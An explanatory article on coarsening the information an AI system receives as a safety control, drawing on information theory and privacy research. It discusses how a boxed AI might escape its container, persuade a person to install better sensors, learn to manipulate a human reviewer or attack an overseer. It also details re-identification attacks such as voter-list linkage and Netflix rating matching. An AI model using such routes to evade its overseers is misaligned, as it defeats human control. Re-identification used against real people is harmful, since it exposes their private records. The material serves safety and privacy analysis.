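# Limiting an AI's capabilities by coarsening the information it can access

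## What it means to control the granularity of an AI's information

The granularity of information is how fine its distinctions are. A street address has finer granularity than the name of a region. Coarse-graining means replacing detailed information with less detailed information, so that several different originals look the same. For example, a weather service publishes a monthly average instead of hourly readings, or a statistics office publishes a region's population instead of a list of residents.

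Some writers on AI safety have proposed coarsening information as a safeguard. An AI system that receives only totals, regions and general findings might lack the details it would need for a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer systems. The safeguard is appealing partly because it acts on data, which people can inspect, and does not depend on the system having good goals. Its weakness is that whoever receives the coarse version can sometimes work out the missing details.

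### Many originals, one coarse version

Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, describes coarse-graining as a many-to-one map that turns a long list of fine-grained variables into a shorter one. Temperature, the standard example, reduces the speeds of all the particles in a gas to a single number proportional to their average squared speed. Countless arrangements of particles give the same temperature, so a thermometer reading can't be used to distinguish them. *Split-Flows* (2025), a paper on simulating molecules, describes the same loss of information, in which all the fine configurations that share one coarse representative become indistinguishable.

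In symbols, let x be the original, f the rule and y = f(x) the coarse version. Someone who holds only y knows that x lies somewhere in the set of originals that f sends to y:

f⁻¹(y) = {x : f(x) = y}

If coarsening a value leaves k equally likely candidates, the recipient is missing log₂ k bits. For example, replacing a birth date with a birth year leaves 365 candidates in an ordinary year, which hides about 8.5 bits. A recipient who has reason to favour some candidates is missing less than log₂ k bits.

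Take a table of six invented people.

| Name | Born | Postcode | Diagnosis | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 May 1977 | 40213 | asthma | 41,300 |
| Ben | 19 Nov 1977 | 40218 | diabetes | 38,700 |
| Carla | 2 Feb 1984 | 40213 | asthma | 52,900 |
| Dev | 30 Aug 1984 | 40218 | depression | 47,200 |
| Eva | 11 Jan 1991 | 40213 | diabetes | 29,900 |
| Finn | 23 Jun 1991 | 40218 | asthma | 33,600 |

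A hospital that wants to share this table can drop the names and then coarsen the rest in four ways.

| Method | Change to the table | What remains of Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising values | Birth dates become years; postcodes lose their last digit | 1977, 4021*, asthma, 41,300 |
| Aggregating | Summary figures replace the six rows | No row; average income 40,600; three people in six have asthma |
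| Rounding or adding noise | Incomes go to the nearest 10,000, or shift by a random amount | 4 May 1977, 40213, asthma, 40,000 |
| Deleting fields | The birth date and income columns disappear | 40213, asthma |

An aggregate is a figure computed over many records, such as a count, total or average. People also use "aggregation" to mean replacing a postcode with its district, but *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024), a review of the privacy literature, uses the word only for operations across records. The distinction is useful because the two methods fail in different ways. Random noise fits the definition of a map only loosely, since the same income can produce a different figure each time. Its effect is similar, though, because several original values could have produced the same figure.

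How much coarsening hides depends on what the reader already knows. Generalising gives Ana and Ben the same birth year and shortened postcode, but their exact incomes still distinguish them. A reader who doesn't know what Ana earns can't use that difference to identify her, but her employer can.

### How the detail comes back

Privacy researchers use the term "auxiliary information" for anything besides the coarse data that the recipient already knows or can obtain. A quasi-identifier is an attribute, such as a birth date, that does not name a person but helps to single one out when combined with other attributes. The recipient can recover the removed detail in three ways.

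Linkage means matching a coarse or nameless record to a record in another source. For example, matching Ana's row in the rounded table to a voter roll that lists her name, birth date and postcode would identify the row as hers, which counts as re-identification.

Reconstruction means working out the detailed values from the coarse outputs. If the average income of six people is 40,600, and the average of the remaining five is 42,000 after Finn moves away, then Finn's income is 6 × 40,600 − 5 × 42,000 = 33,600.

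Inference from prior knowledge does not require a second dataset or a second total, because it relies on knowledge of how the world works. If a hospital deletes the diagnosis column but leaves the prescriptions, a prescription for an inhaler still suggests asthma.

Linkage, reconstruction and prior knowledge all help narrow down the candidates. Linkage and reconstruction rule some out, while prior knowledge usually leaves them all possible but makes some much more likely than the rest.

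The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) sets three criteria for calling data anonymous: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), these mean, respectively, that no one can single out one record from the others, join records to outside information in a way that identifies someone, or deduce enough about an individual to single them out without a direct match. Under the draft, the same file can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, because the two have different means of identifying people. The same must hold for an AI system, so a table that is coarse enough for a clerk may not be coarse enough for a model that has read much of the public internet and can search the rest.

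### Less detail and missing topics

Removing detail is different from removing a whole topic. Someone can still learn chemistry, in less detail, from a textbook without quantities and temperatures, but can't learn it, at least not directly, from a library without chemistry books.

Developers can remove a whole topic or only its detail through data filtering, which means excluding chosen material from a model's data before training. Leaving out every viral genome removes a topic, while keeping the genomes but leaving out laboratory measurements of what each mutation does removes detail. Mathematically, removing a topic is an extreme case of removing detail, because it maps every original to the same blank. But a model trained on the coarse version has an outline and only needs to fill it in, whereas a model trained without the topic must first rebuild the outline from whatever neighbouring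 subjects remain. Removing the topic may well be safer, provided that someone can define where the topic ends.

### Where a developer can coarsen

The earliest place to coarsen an AI's information is its training data. Most current models go through pretraining, a long initial training on a large body of data, and then fine-tuning, a shorter training on a smaller, chosen set. Coarsening the data at either stage affects what the model knows without being given documents. Besides cutting text, this can mean replacing data with another representation. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends that secure research facilities hold summaries or embeddings of genetic sequences instead of the raw sequences where feasible. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, an image or a DNA sequence. It looks opaque to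 a person, but a machine may still be able to extract information from it.

A developer can also coarsen the documents and search results that a trained model reads while it works. This matters most for language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as search and code. An agent that plans hospital staffing could receive the number of patients on each ward without ever opening a patient's file. The developer can easily change what an agent reads from one task to the next, which is hard to do with training data.

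Coarsening can also apply to an AI's sensors and tools. In an outline of the control problem published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher divides a typical AI into a sensor that takes in information, a processor that transforms it and an actuator that acts on the world. Coarsening the sensor could mean using a low-resolution camera or a location reading that gives only the city. Coarsening a tool could mean using a database that returns counts but not individual rows. The system can still choose its own queries, and Gadotti and colleagues warn that this freedom gives an attacker more options than a fixed set of published tables does.

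These controls depend on one another. A model can use what it learned in training, and anything its search tool can fetch, to infer details missing from a coarse document. Blurring the location in a photograph achieves little if the model learned from millions of sharp, labelled photographs of the same streets. Developers therefore have to judge coarsening at one point against the detail available at all the others.

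### Where the proposal comes from

The best-known treatment of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom divides safeguards into those that shape an AI's goals and those that limit what it can do. The second group includes "stunting", which means restricting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information. A developer can stunt a system by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or supplying it with only a narrow range of data.

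Bostrom sees a dilemma in stunting an AI. A system stunted too little may find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one stunted too much is ordinary software of no special use. Safely stunting one AI also doesn't prevent somebody else from building an unstunted one. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares such methods to slowing down AI research, since they buy time for a better solution. It adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system might still do useful work.

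Bostrom imagines an AI with no sensors whose memory holds only facts about peptide chemistry. He doubts that this would keep a superintelligence ignorant of everything else, because any fact can bear on any topic given the right background knowledge. Which peptides chemists have studied, and by what methods, is evidence about their instruments, the industry that makes those instruments, and the society that paid for the work. The choice of which facts to include in the database is another clue. The system might also study its own source code, or reason from scratch about which physical laws are likely and what kinds of life they would produce. Bostrom concludes that it would be imprudent to make information deprivation the main check on a superintelligence, though he thinks some other forms of stunting, such as limits on hardware, could play a supporting role during development.

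Bostrom's argument is hard to dismiss, but it is hard to use because it doesn't estimate how much a superintelligence could infer from how little information. His example also restricts the topic of the information but not its granularity. The facts about peptides keep their full detail, and that detail contains much of the evidence about instruments and methods. A measurement to six decimal places reveals the quality of the equipment, while the same measurement rounded to a whole number reveals much less. The argument is therefore stronger against a narrow but detailed database than against a coarse one, although his point about background knowledge applies to both.

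Others have been more hopeful. A 2015 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested separating a system's ability to learn from its knowledge, so that its makers could constrain the information it starts with. Convergence Analysis, a research group, later proposed "input boxing", which means containing an AI by limiting the information that reaches it, and suggested that this limit could hold however intelligent the system is. The proposals closest to policy are in biology. More than 100 researchers have endorsed data controls to guard against harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development, and Bloomfield and colleagues have drafted graded restrictions on a narrow class of pathogen data.

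### Why the evidence comes from privacy research

Most of what we know about whether coarse-graining works comes from research on data privacy rather than dangerous AI. Hospitals, census offices and phone companies have coarsened personal records for decades to share them, and researchers have spent much of that time trying to undo the coarsening. Gadotti and colleagues trace linkage back to a 1959 proposal. Researchers usually specify what an attacker wants and what auxiliary information the attacker holds, run the attack, and compare the result with the true records. This comparison shows whether the attack succeeded, whereas arguments about what a clever reader might infer can rarely be checked this way.

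*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, reports that a growing body of research since the mid-1990s has shown that removing identifying information is not enough to protect privacy, although people had thought for decades that it was. Granularity is part of the explanation. The EDPB notes that re-identification is more likely to succeed against individual records with many attributes and high resolution. Gadotti and colleagues find that publishing only aggregates makes data substantially less vulnerable in practice, though they do not consider aggregates anonymous by default. They also describe a trade-off between privacy and usefulness that closely resembles Bostrom's dilemma. When records have many attributes, blurring them enough to hide people's identities tends to ruin the data for analysis.

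This record with personal data may not carry over to dangerous capabilities, which are probably harder to withhold. Ana's diagnosis is a particular fact. No law of biology settles that she has asthma and Ben does not, so a recipient needs some trace of her, in the data or elsewhere, to learn it. The ability to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system rests on general regularities, which show up in many datasets and which a capable scientist can rediscover by experiment. Privacy research also treats the survival of general patterns as a success, because analysts want those patterns from the data. A method that hides every patient while preserving the relation between a gene and a disease can therefore succeed at protecting privacy and still do nothing for biosecurity.

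However, a privacy attack can succeed by recovering one record, whereas a harmful project may need a long series of details that are all correct together. Reconstructing most of the values in a hospital's records would be a serious privacy breach, but an equally accurate reconstruction of technical details might still be useless to someone trying to build a weapon.

Bloomfield and colleagues say they were inspired by the literature on securing private data. Their scheme assumes that a model's capabilities stay close to the information in its training data. They accept that the scheme would need revision if biological models turn out to generalise well enough from large amounts of a few kinds of data.

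## How far limited information bounds any reasoner

Information theory sets the same upper limit on what a clerk and a superintelligence could infer from Bostrom's peptide database, but it doesn't determine how much a superintelligence would infer. People still dispute how close real reasoners come to that limit and how much they already know before they see the coarse data.

### The data-processing inequality

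Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For k equally likely values this comes to log₂ k bits, so a fair coin has one. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces someone's uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

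Let X be the original data, Y the coarse version and Z anything that a reasoner works out from Y, such as a guess or a full reconstruction. The data-processing inequality is

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

No computation on a coarse input adds information about the original. To prove this, let X be the original, Y the coarse input, and Z the result of the computation. Z depends on X only through Y, so Y and Z together contain exactly as much information about X as Y alone. They also contain at least as much as Z alone, so Z can't contain more information about X than Y does.

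The inequality applies only when Z depends on X through Y alone. Using random numbers doesn't violate this condition, because they have no connection with X, but using a second source of information about X does. If Ana's employer combines her blurred record with the payroll, the conclusion depends on her true record through both, so the inequality no longer limits the conclusion to what the blurred record contains.

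### A 20-bit secret behind a 12-bit summary

Suppose a computer draws a secret uniformly at random from 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, and a reasoner sees only a 12-bit summary of it. The summary has at most 2¹² = 4,096 values. For each value the reasoner can settle on one best guess, so there are at most 4,096 secrets that it would ever guess correctly at the first try. The chance that the computer drew one of them is at most

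4,096 / 1,048,576 = 1/256

More computing power doesn't change this figure.

This figure is an average, however, and a badly designed summary can expose some secrets completely without changing it. Suppose 4,095 of the secrets each have their own summary value and the other 1,044,481 share the last one. A reasoner still succeeds once in 256 draws on average, but it can identify any of those 4,095 secrets with certainty from the summary. Unusual records in a coarsened dataset can be exposed in the same way.

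Eight bits of auxiliary information can remove the protection for everyone. If the summary divides the secrets evenly, 256 candidates remain, and a second source that distinguishes them all leaves only one. But if three of the bits repeat what the summary already revealed, only five help, and 256 / 2⁵ = 8 candidates remain.

Being able to test guesses has the same effect. If a login screen accepts or rejects each attempt, the reasoner can try the 256 candidates in turn and will find the right one after 128.5 attempts on average. Limiting it to three attempts brings its chance of success back down to 3/256, or about 1.2%. It learns very little from rejections, since the answer to the first guess provides only about 0.04 bits of information. A tool that answers any yes-or-no question is much more dangerous, because the reasoner can ask whether the secret is in the first half of the list, keep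 halving what remains, and find it in eight questions.

The 1/256 figure also depends on the secret being uniformly random. Suppose 90% of secrets come from a list of 4,096, and the summary gives each secret on the list a different value. A reasoner who knows the list can then guess correctly at least 90% of the time from the same 12 bits.

If K stands for everything the reasoner knew beforehand, its total information about X is

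I(X;K,Y) = I(X;K) + I(X;Y|K)

Coarsening Y doesn't change the first term. The second term, the information Y adds for someone who already has K, can be larger than I(X;Y). Encryption with a random key as long as the message is an extreme case. The encrypted text reveals nothing on its own but reveals the whole message to someone who holds the key. This is another form of Bostrom's point about background knowledge.

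### From knowing to controlling

Developers worry less about what an AI knows than about what it can do. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a bound that connects the two. They distinguished open-loop control, in which a controller acts without looking, like a heater on a timer, from closed-loop control, in which it first observes the system, like a thermostat. Let X be the state of the system and C the state of the controller, and let ΔH be the amount by which the controller's action reduces the uncertainty about the system's state. Then

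ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_open is the best that the controller could do blind. Each bit that it observes buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Their simplest example is a system that is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without observing the state, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty, because an unknown bit is still unknown after a flip. If it observes the state first and flips only the 1s, the system always ends in state 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong a tenth of the time, the controller gets 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

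A longer paper by the same pair, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives an example with a coarse-grained sensor. An object lies somewhere in an interval of width ε, and the sensor reports only which grid cell of width Δ contains it. This gives the controller log₂(ε/Δ) bits, all of which it can use. If an object is somewhere along eight metres of track and the sensor reports only which metre, the controller has three bits and can bring the object to within half a metre of its target. Doubling the cell width removes exactly one bit. The controller needs more information in a chaotic system, because small differences grow at every step. If each available action expands the uncertainty by at least λ bits, the controller has to observe at least λ bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

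These results support using coarse sensors to guard against delicate manipulation. They give much less support for using them against crude harm, because of the term ΔH_open. Touchette and Lloyd note that an action needs no observation if it sends every starting state to the same final state. For example, demolishing a house requires far less knowledge of its contents than rearranging the furniture does.

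### Input boxing and the password

The input-boxing proposal builds on this bound. Let I_T be the information that an agent has at time T, including what it started with, and let I_X be the information about the outside world that some action X requires. The agent can't do X while I_T < I_X, so if X is the easiest way out of its container, it can't escape during that time. The proposal assumes that the agent makes every valid deduction from the information it has, so only its starting knowledge and its inputs are left to restrict.

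A related conjecture was that observing N more bits lets an agent steer the world by at most N more bits. The researcher who posed it abandoned it after finding a counterexample. In the counterexample, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but it outputs 0 unless the sender also supplies the correct 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Observing the password lets the sender get all million bits through, far more than the 50-bit increase the conjecture allows.

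This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how precisely a controller can fix the final state. Without the password, the sender can already fix it precisely, since the output will almost certainly be 0. The password lets the sender choose among 2^1,000,000 outputs. That ability is closer to what makes a system dangerous, so the theorem offers less protection than its one-for-one exchange suggests.

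Proponents of input boxing reply that a password is useful only because it lets the agent gather or unlock further information. If the box blocks that further information too, they argue, the immediate value of any piece of information can't exceed what it contains plus what the agent already knew. This reply works for many real passwords, such as a database login, which is worth little to an agent that can never read the database. But it doesn't answer the original example, in which the sender reads nothing after learning the password and only transmits a message of its own. Launch codes and payment authorisations work the same way.

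The inequality I_T < I_X still holds, but mostly because it is nearly true by definition. To use it, a developer would need a lower limit on I_X and an upper limit on I_T. The password example shows that I_X can be tiny when something powerful already exists behind a lock. The agent must also know that the lock exists and what it opens, which may take more information than the password itself, but a model trained on a wide range of text is likely to know both.

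I_T is hard to limit because sensors pick up more than their designers intend. Even a 64-by-64-pixel camera with 16 shades of grey and 24 frames a second can deliver up to 393,216 bits a second, and nearby voices might make its picture vibrate slightly. *Interface-bound agents #2*, an exploratory blog post by billjackson7, distinguishes extracting more information from an existing sensor, which can never exceed the channel's capacity, from getting a better sensor, perhaps by persuading a person to install one. A developer can calculate the channel's capacity in advance, but persuasion is much harder to rule out.

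A pretrained language model raises a more basic problem, since its I_T is enormous before it receives any input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) refers to the terabytes of information that frontier models have encoded, and a single terabyte is eight trillion bits. Counting total bits therefore looks like a hopeless way to box such a model, but the total is irrelevant to protecting one particular secret. Nothing in those terabytes gives any information about a password that a computer drew at random yesterday, so the 1/256 bound applies to the model exactly as it does to a person. Input limits can still protect keys, passwords and facts about people who have left no other trace, but not a technique that the model has already learned from its training data.

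### How much a falling apple reveals

A reasoner that starts with almost no knowledge of the world is a better test of what data alone can teach. The short story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a humanity with an average IQ of 140 that notices stars flickering in a pattern, one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits received turn out to form a picture from another universe with different physics. The next picture arrives ten years later. Physicists begin to work out how objects in that universe move from the second picture, make a major correction after the third, and find that the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Humanity eventually understands the senders well enough to escape into their world, which takes three days by the senders' clocks.

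Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he objects to assuming that this limit must be close to human performance. Singling out one theory from all those that fit in a kilobyte takes about 8,000 bits of evidence. The first picture in the story has more than 500 times as many bits, which makes his claim easier to take seriously, although many of them are redundant.

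The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in 2023 that most of those bits would be useless. Once a few frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, the next thousand add almost nothing. A sharper camera wouldn't help much either if the relevant effect were too small to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. In the video they fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract. An accelerating spaceship would explain the fall just as well as an unseen planet, and more simply. Physicists distinguished between such explanations by building special equipment and isolating one variable at a time.

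titotal then reveals that the two pictures illustrating the reply, of an apple and of some grass, are computer-generated, and that neither program contains Newtonian gravity or general relativity. This is less decisive than it looks, because a superintelligence might infer something about the world in which people made the pictures. It's also unclear how heavily a reasoner should penalise general relativity for complexity, since that depends on which mathematics it treats as basic. And titotal argues against a stronger claim than the original, one in which the superintelligence finds the theories likely and doesn't merely consider them.

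But titotal has the better case on the apple example. Yudkowsky himself accepts that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity conveys nothing about it, and three webcam frames contain hardly any bits that correlate with the difference between Newton's gravity and Einstein's. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to what someone can learn from it. Coarse-graining can work well if it removes the few bits that distinguish one answer from another, but discarding 99% of a file can fail if those bits remain. Yudkowsky's wider warning still stands, because human experts' failure to find a pattern in coarse data is weak evidence that the pattern isn't there. As titotal concedes, no real AI would be as constrained as the one in the example. A pretrained model would already have learned relativity from textbooks.

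### What a reasoner can deduce without observing

Restricting a reasoner's inputs limits what it can observe, but it can still learn by thinking. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess from the rules alone. According to the data-processing inequality, it learned nothing, because the rules already determine which moves are good. They attribute this result to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. An observer with limited computing power may be unable to work out an answer that its information fully determines. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but someone who knows the product may be unable to find them.

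When current models fail to extract a detail from coarse data, the detail may be gone, or it may only be hard to compute. If it is gone, no later model can recover it from that data alone. If it is still there but takes too much computation to extract, the protection lasts only until more computing power is available or someone finds a better method.

It is also hard to judge in advance how much a reasoner can deduce from a set of rules. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Each model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Three of the rules were almost equally short, but the models quickly learned to predict the first perfectly, made no progress on the second, and kept improving on the third as the researchers added computing power. When predicting eight steps of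 the second rule forwards, a model did as well as theory allows, but it persistently fell short when working backwards from the result to the starting row. Working back from coarse-grained information to the original details is a similar problem, except that coarse-graining may also have removed the information needed to solve it.

One proposal in AI safety would restrict deduction directly by limiting an agent's "logical information", meaning what it learns from running computations. Suppose an agent is designing a cancer treatment, a human reviewer must approve its plan, and the developers don't want the agent to learn how to manipulate the reviewer. An overseer program checks each computation the agent requests and blocks it if the result would make the overseer much better at predicting the reviewer. The overseer is at least as good a predictor as the agent, so if the overseer still can't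 predict the reviewer, the agent shouldn't be able to either.

The post that introduced the proposal became mainly a list of its faults. The agent learns from a refusal that the computation had something to do with the reviewer. A stored result that was harmless at first can become revealing once the agent has thought about it for longer. An overseer that can already predict the reviewer would learn nothing about the reviewer from any computation, so it would allow them all. An approved computation might contain a superintelligence that attacks the overseer. The hardest problem is that a useful plan is one the reviewer would accept, so looking for one already involves learning about the reviewer.

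The effect of withholding a detail therefore depends on whether the model can deduce it from what it already knows. Withholding a random password works because the model can't deduce it. AlphaZero, however, learned to play chess well without human games, since good play follows from the rules. Much of chemistry and biology probably lies between these two cases. The laws of physics determine how a molecule will behave, but the exact calculation often takes too much computation, so scientists measure the answer instead. Withholding those measurements can delay a model for as long as it can neither do the calculation nor run the experiment. Researchers can use models trained only on old texts to test how far deduction can replace the missing data.

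## Linking coarse records to outside data

In the example of the 20-bit secret, eight bits from a second source were enough to undo the protection of a coarse summary. With personal records, the second source can be an ordinary public list that an attacker links to the coarse data. Coarsening stops this attack quite well when the two sources share only a few fields, but much less well for records that list dozens of small events for each person.

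### A voter list and three fields

Massachusetts' Group Insurance Commission released records on about 135,000 state employees and their families. It believed the records were anonymous because they had no names, but the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that they weren't. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney 2000) describes how she bought the voter registration list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postcode), birth date and sex. Many sets of medical records also contain the last three.

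An attacker finds the fields that both files contain, then looks up a target in the file with names and checks whether anyone else there has the same values. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining k-anonymity*, gives the figures for Sweeney's best-known target, Governor William Weld. Six Cambridge voters shared his birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. The attacker then finds the medical records with the same birth date, sex and ZIP code and can put a name to the diagnoses and medications in them.

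Such a match can be wrong, because a voter list omits residents who haven't registered, and one of them might have the same ZIP code, sex and birth date as the target. In Cambridge this was unlikely for any given voter, because there were far more possible combinations than people. Sweeney counted five ZIP codes, two sexes and a century of birth dates, which makes 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters.

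### Counting the bits

The United States has about 340 million residents, so singling out one of them takes log₂ 340,000,000 ≈ 28.3 bits of information. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* estimates that ZIP code, sex and birth date together supply 29.7 bits, with about 14 from the ZIP code, 1 from sex and 15 from the birth date.

ZIP code, sex and birth date together provide 1.4 bits more than an attacker needs to identify one person, but they don't make everyone unique, because some combinations belong to several people and many belong to nobody. Cook (2018), in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, compares the 9,330 residents of an average ZIP code with the 78 × 365 × 2 = 56,940 possible combinations of birth date and sex. If each resident's combination were random, about 85% of the residents would have one that no other resident has.

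Now suppose that a publisher replaces the birth date with the birth year, which leaves about 78 values, and cuts the ZIP code to its first three digits, which leaves at most 1,000. The three fields then supply at most

log₂ 78 + log₂ 1,000 + log₂ 2 ≈ 6.3 + 10.0 + 1.0 = 17.3 bits

The attacker is at least 11 bits short, and an average combination fits about 2,200 people.

Under US health privacy law, hospitals can de-identify records by following a checklist that requires roughly this much coarsening. According to *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026), they must reduce dates to the year and group all ages above 89 together. They may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area those digits cover has more than 20,000 residents. An area just above that limit would still have about 128 people for each combination of birth year and sex. But the hospital must also have no actual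 knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. A rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease would fail that condition even after completing the checklist.

### Is it 87% or 63%?

Sweeney estimated from 1990 census counts that 87% of Americans were probably unique by ZIP code, sex and birth date. Golle (2006) repeated the estimate in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for the 2000 one. Both also made estimates for coarser fields. The table shows the percentage of people who are unique when an attacker knows their sex and the listed fields, with Sweeney's estimates in the first column of figures and Golle's in the second.

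| Fields | 1990 census | 2000 census |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, full birth date | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| ZIP code, year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County, full birth date | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| County, month and year of birth | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| County, year of birth | 0.00004% | 0.0% |

Golle couldn't explain the gap in the first row, but guessed that it came partly from the way the 1990 census tabulated ages by ZIP code. Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of the gap. She split the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and compared the size of each group with its number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. People aged 19 to 24, for example, have 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as unique, and if it had more, she counted none. But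 if 4,000 people were spread at random over 4,380 combinations, only about 40% of them would have a combination that nobody else shared.

Golle allowed for these coincidences. If n people of one sex in one place were born in the same year, and births fall evenly across the year, the expected number with a birthday to themselves is

n × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹

For 100 people this comes to about 76. His lower figure also fits the fact that most people live in large ZIP codes. The calculation that gave 85% for an average ZIP code gives 63% for one with 26,000 residents.

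The all-or-nothing rule probably also explains why Sweeney's figures are lower than Golle's in some of the other rows. When a group is too large, her rule counts nobody in it as unique, although a few people usually are.

The dispute hardly affects the case for coarsening. In both analyses, removing the day of birth leaves only about 4% of people unique within their ZIP code. The day carries about five bits of information, and the three fields together had only 1.4 bits more than needed to identify a person.

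People who aren't unique may still be easy to identify. Golle found that county, sex and full birth date leave 43.6% of the population in groups of five or fewer, where a little extra knowledge could easily single someone out. Birth year, sex and ZIP code protect people much better. Among people under 50, the median person shares all three with about 200 others, and nine in ten are in groups of at least 40.

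### Hiding in a group

In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Sweeney used the size of these groups to define a standard called k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. To achieve this, the publisher generalises values and deletes any rows still in groups smaller than k. An attacker who knows all of a person's quasi-identifiers then finds at least k matching rows.

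The six invented patients from the hospital table can form a 2-anonymous table, once the hospital removes names and incomes.

| Born | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–84 | 40213 | asthma |
| 1977–84 | 40213 | asthma |
| 1977–84 | 40218 | diabetes |
| 1977–84 | 40218 | depression |
| 1991 | 4021* | diabetes |
| 1991 | 4021* | asthma |

A colleague who knows that Ana was born in 1977 and lives in postcode 40213 can't tell which of the first two rows is hers. But both rows list asthma, so the colleague learns her diagnosis anyway. A larger group would have the same weakness if everyone in it had the same disease.

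Researchers addressed this in two steps, which Rijo summarises. A 2006 standard, l-diversity, requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive values. A 2007 standard, t-closeness, requires the mix of values in each group to stay close to the mix in the whole table, because even a varied group can reveal that its members are much more likely than others to have a disease.

Publishing a second version of the table can also reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose the hospital releases another 2-anonymous version that gives exact birth years and shortens every postcode to 4021*. It shows that patients born in 1977 have asthma or diabetes. Ben was born in 1977 and lives in 40218, so the first version shows that he has diabetes or depression. He must have diabetes, because it is the only diagnosis in both lists. Overlapping totals can expose people in a similar way, and US Census Bureau researchers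 have used them to reconstruct individual census records.

k-anonymity requires the publisher to decide in advance which columns an attacker might know. This is manageable for a hospital file with a birth date and a postcode, but much harder for a record of everything someone has bought, searched for or watched, because almost any entry might be known to a friend or posted online.

### The Netflix Prize

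In October 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the date of each rating but no names. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and dates, they probably couldn't find them reliably in the data, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the entries.

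Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this was wrong. Their attack starts with a few films that the target has rated, perhaps with approximate dates, and gives every record in the dataset a score. For each known film, a record earns points if its rating and date are close to what the attacker expects. The algorithm multiplies those points by

1 / log n

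where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Obscure films therefore count for more. A film with 100 ratings gets 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000, since far fewer people could match on it by accident. The algorithm accepts the top-scoring record only if its lead over the second-best is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of the scores. Otherwise it reports no match, which guards against naming the wrong person when the target isn't in the sample.

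An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to single out 68%. Without any dates, an attacker with six of eight ratings correct could single out 84% of subscribers, provided that the films were outside the 500 most popular. Identifying one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, and a few imprecisely known ratings supplied nearly all of it.

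The attack also works on coarsened data. Blurring the published dates has the same effect on the algorithm as an attacker's vague memory of them, so the result for dates with a 14-day error suggests that shifting every date by up to two weeks would have given subscribers little protection. Grouping the records so that each matched at least one other wouldn't have worked either. Most subscribers had no close neighbour in the dataset, even when the researchers compared only the lists of films, so Netflix would have had to destroy most of the detail that contestants needed.

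These percentages come from simulations in which the researchers took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. They also ran a much smaller test with real outside data, comparing the dataset with the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They found strong matches for two users. One matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the next candidate, and the other scored 15 above. Netflix never confirmed the names, and the researchers called the test a proof of concept, but chance is very unlikely to explain leads that large. Language-model agents have since repeated the attack.

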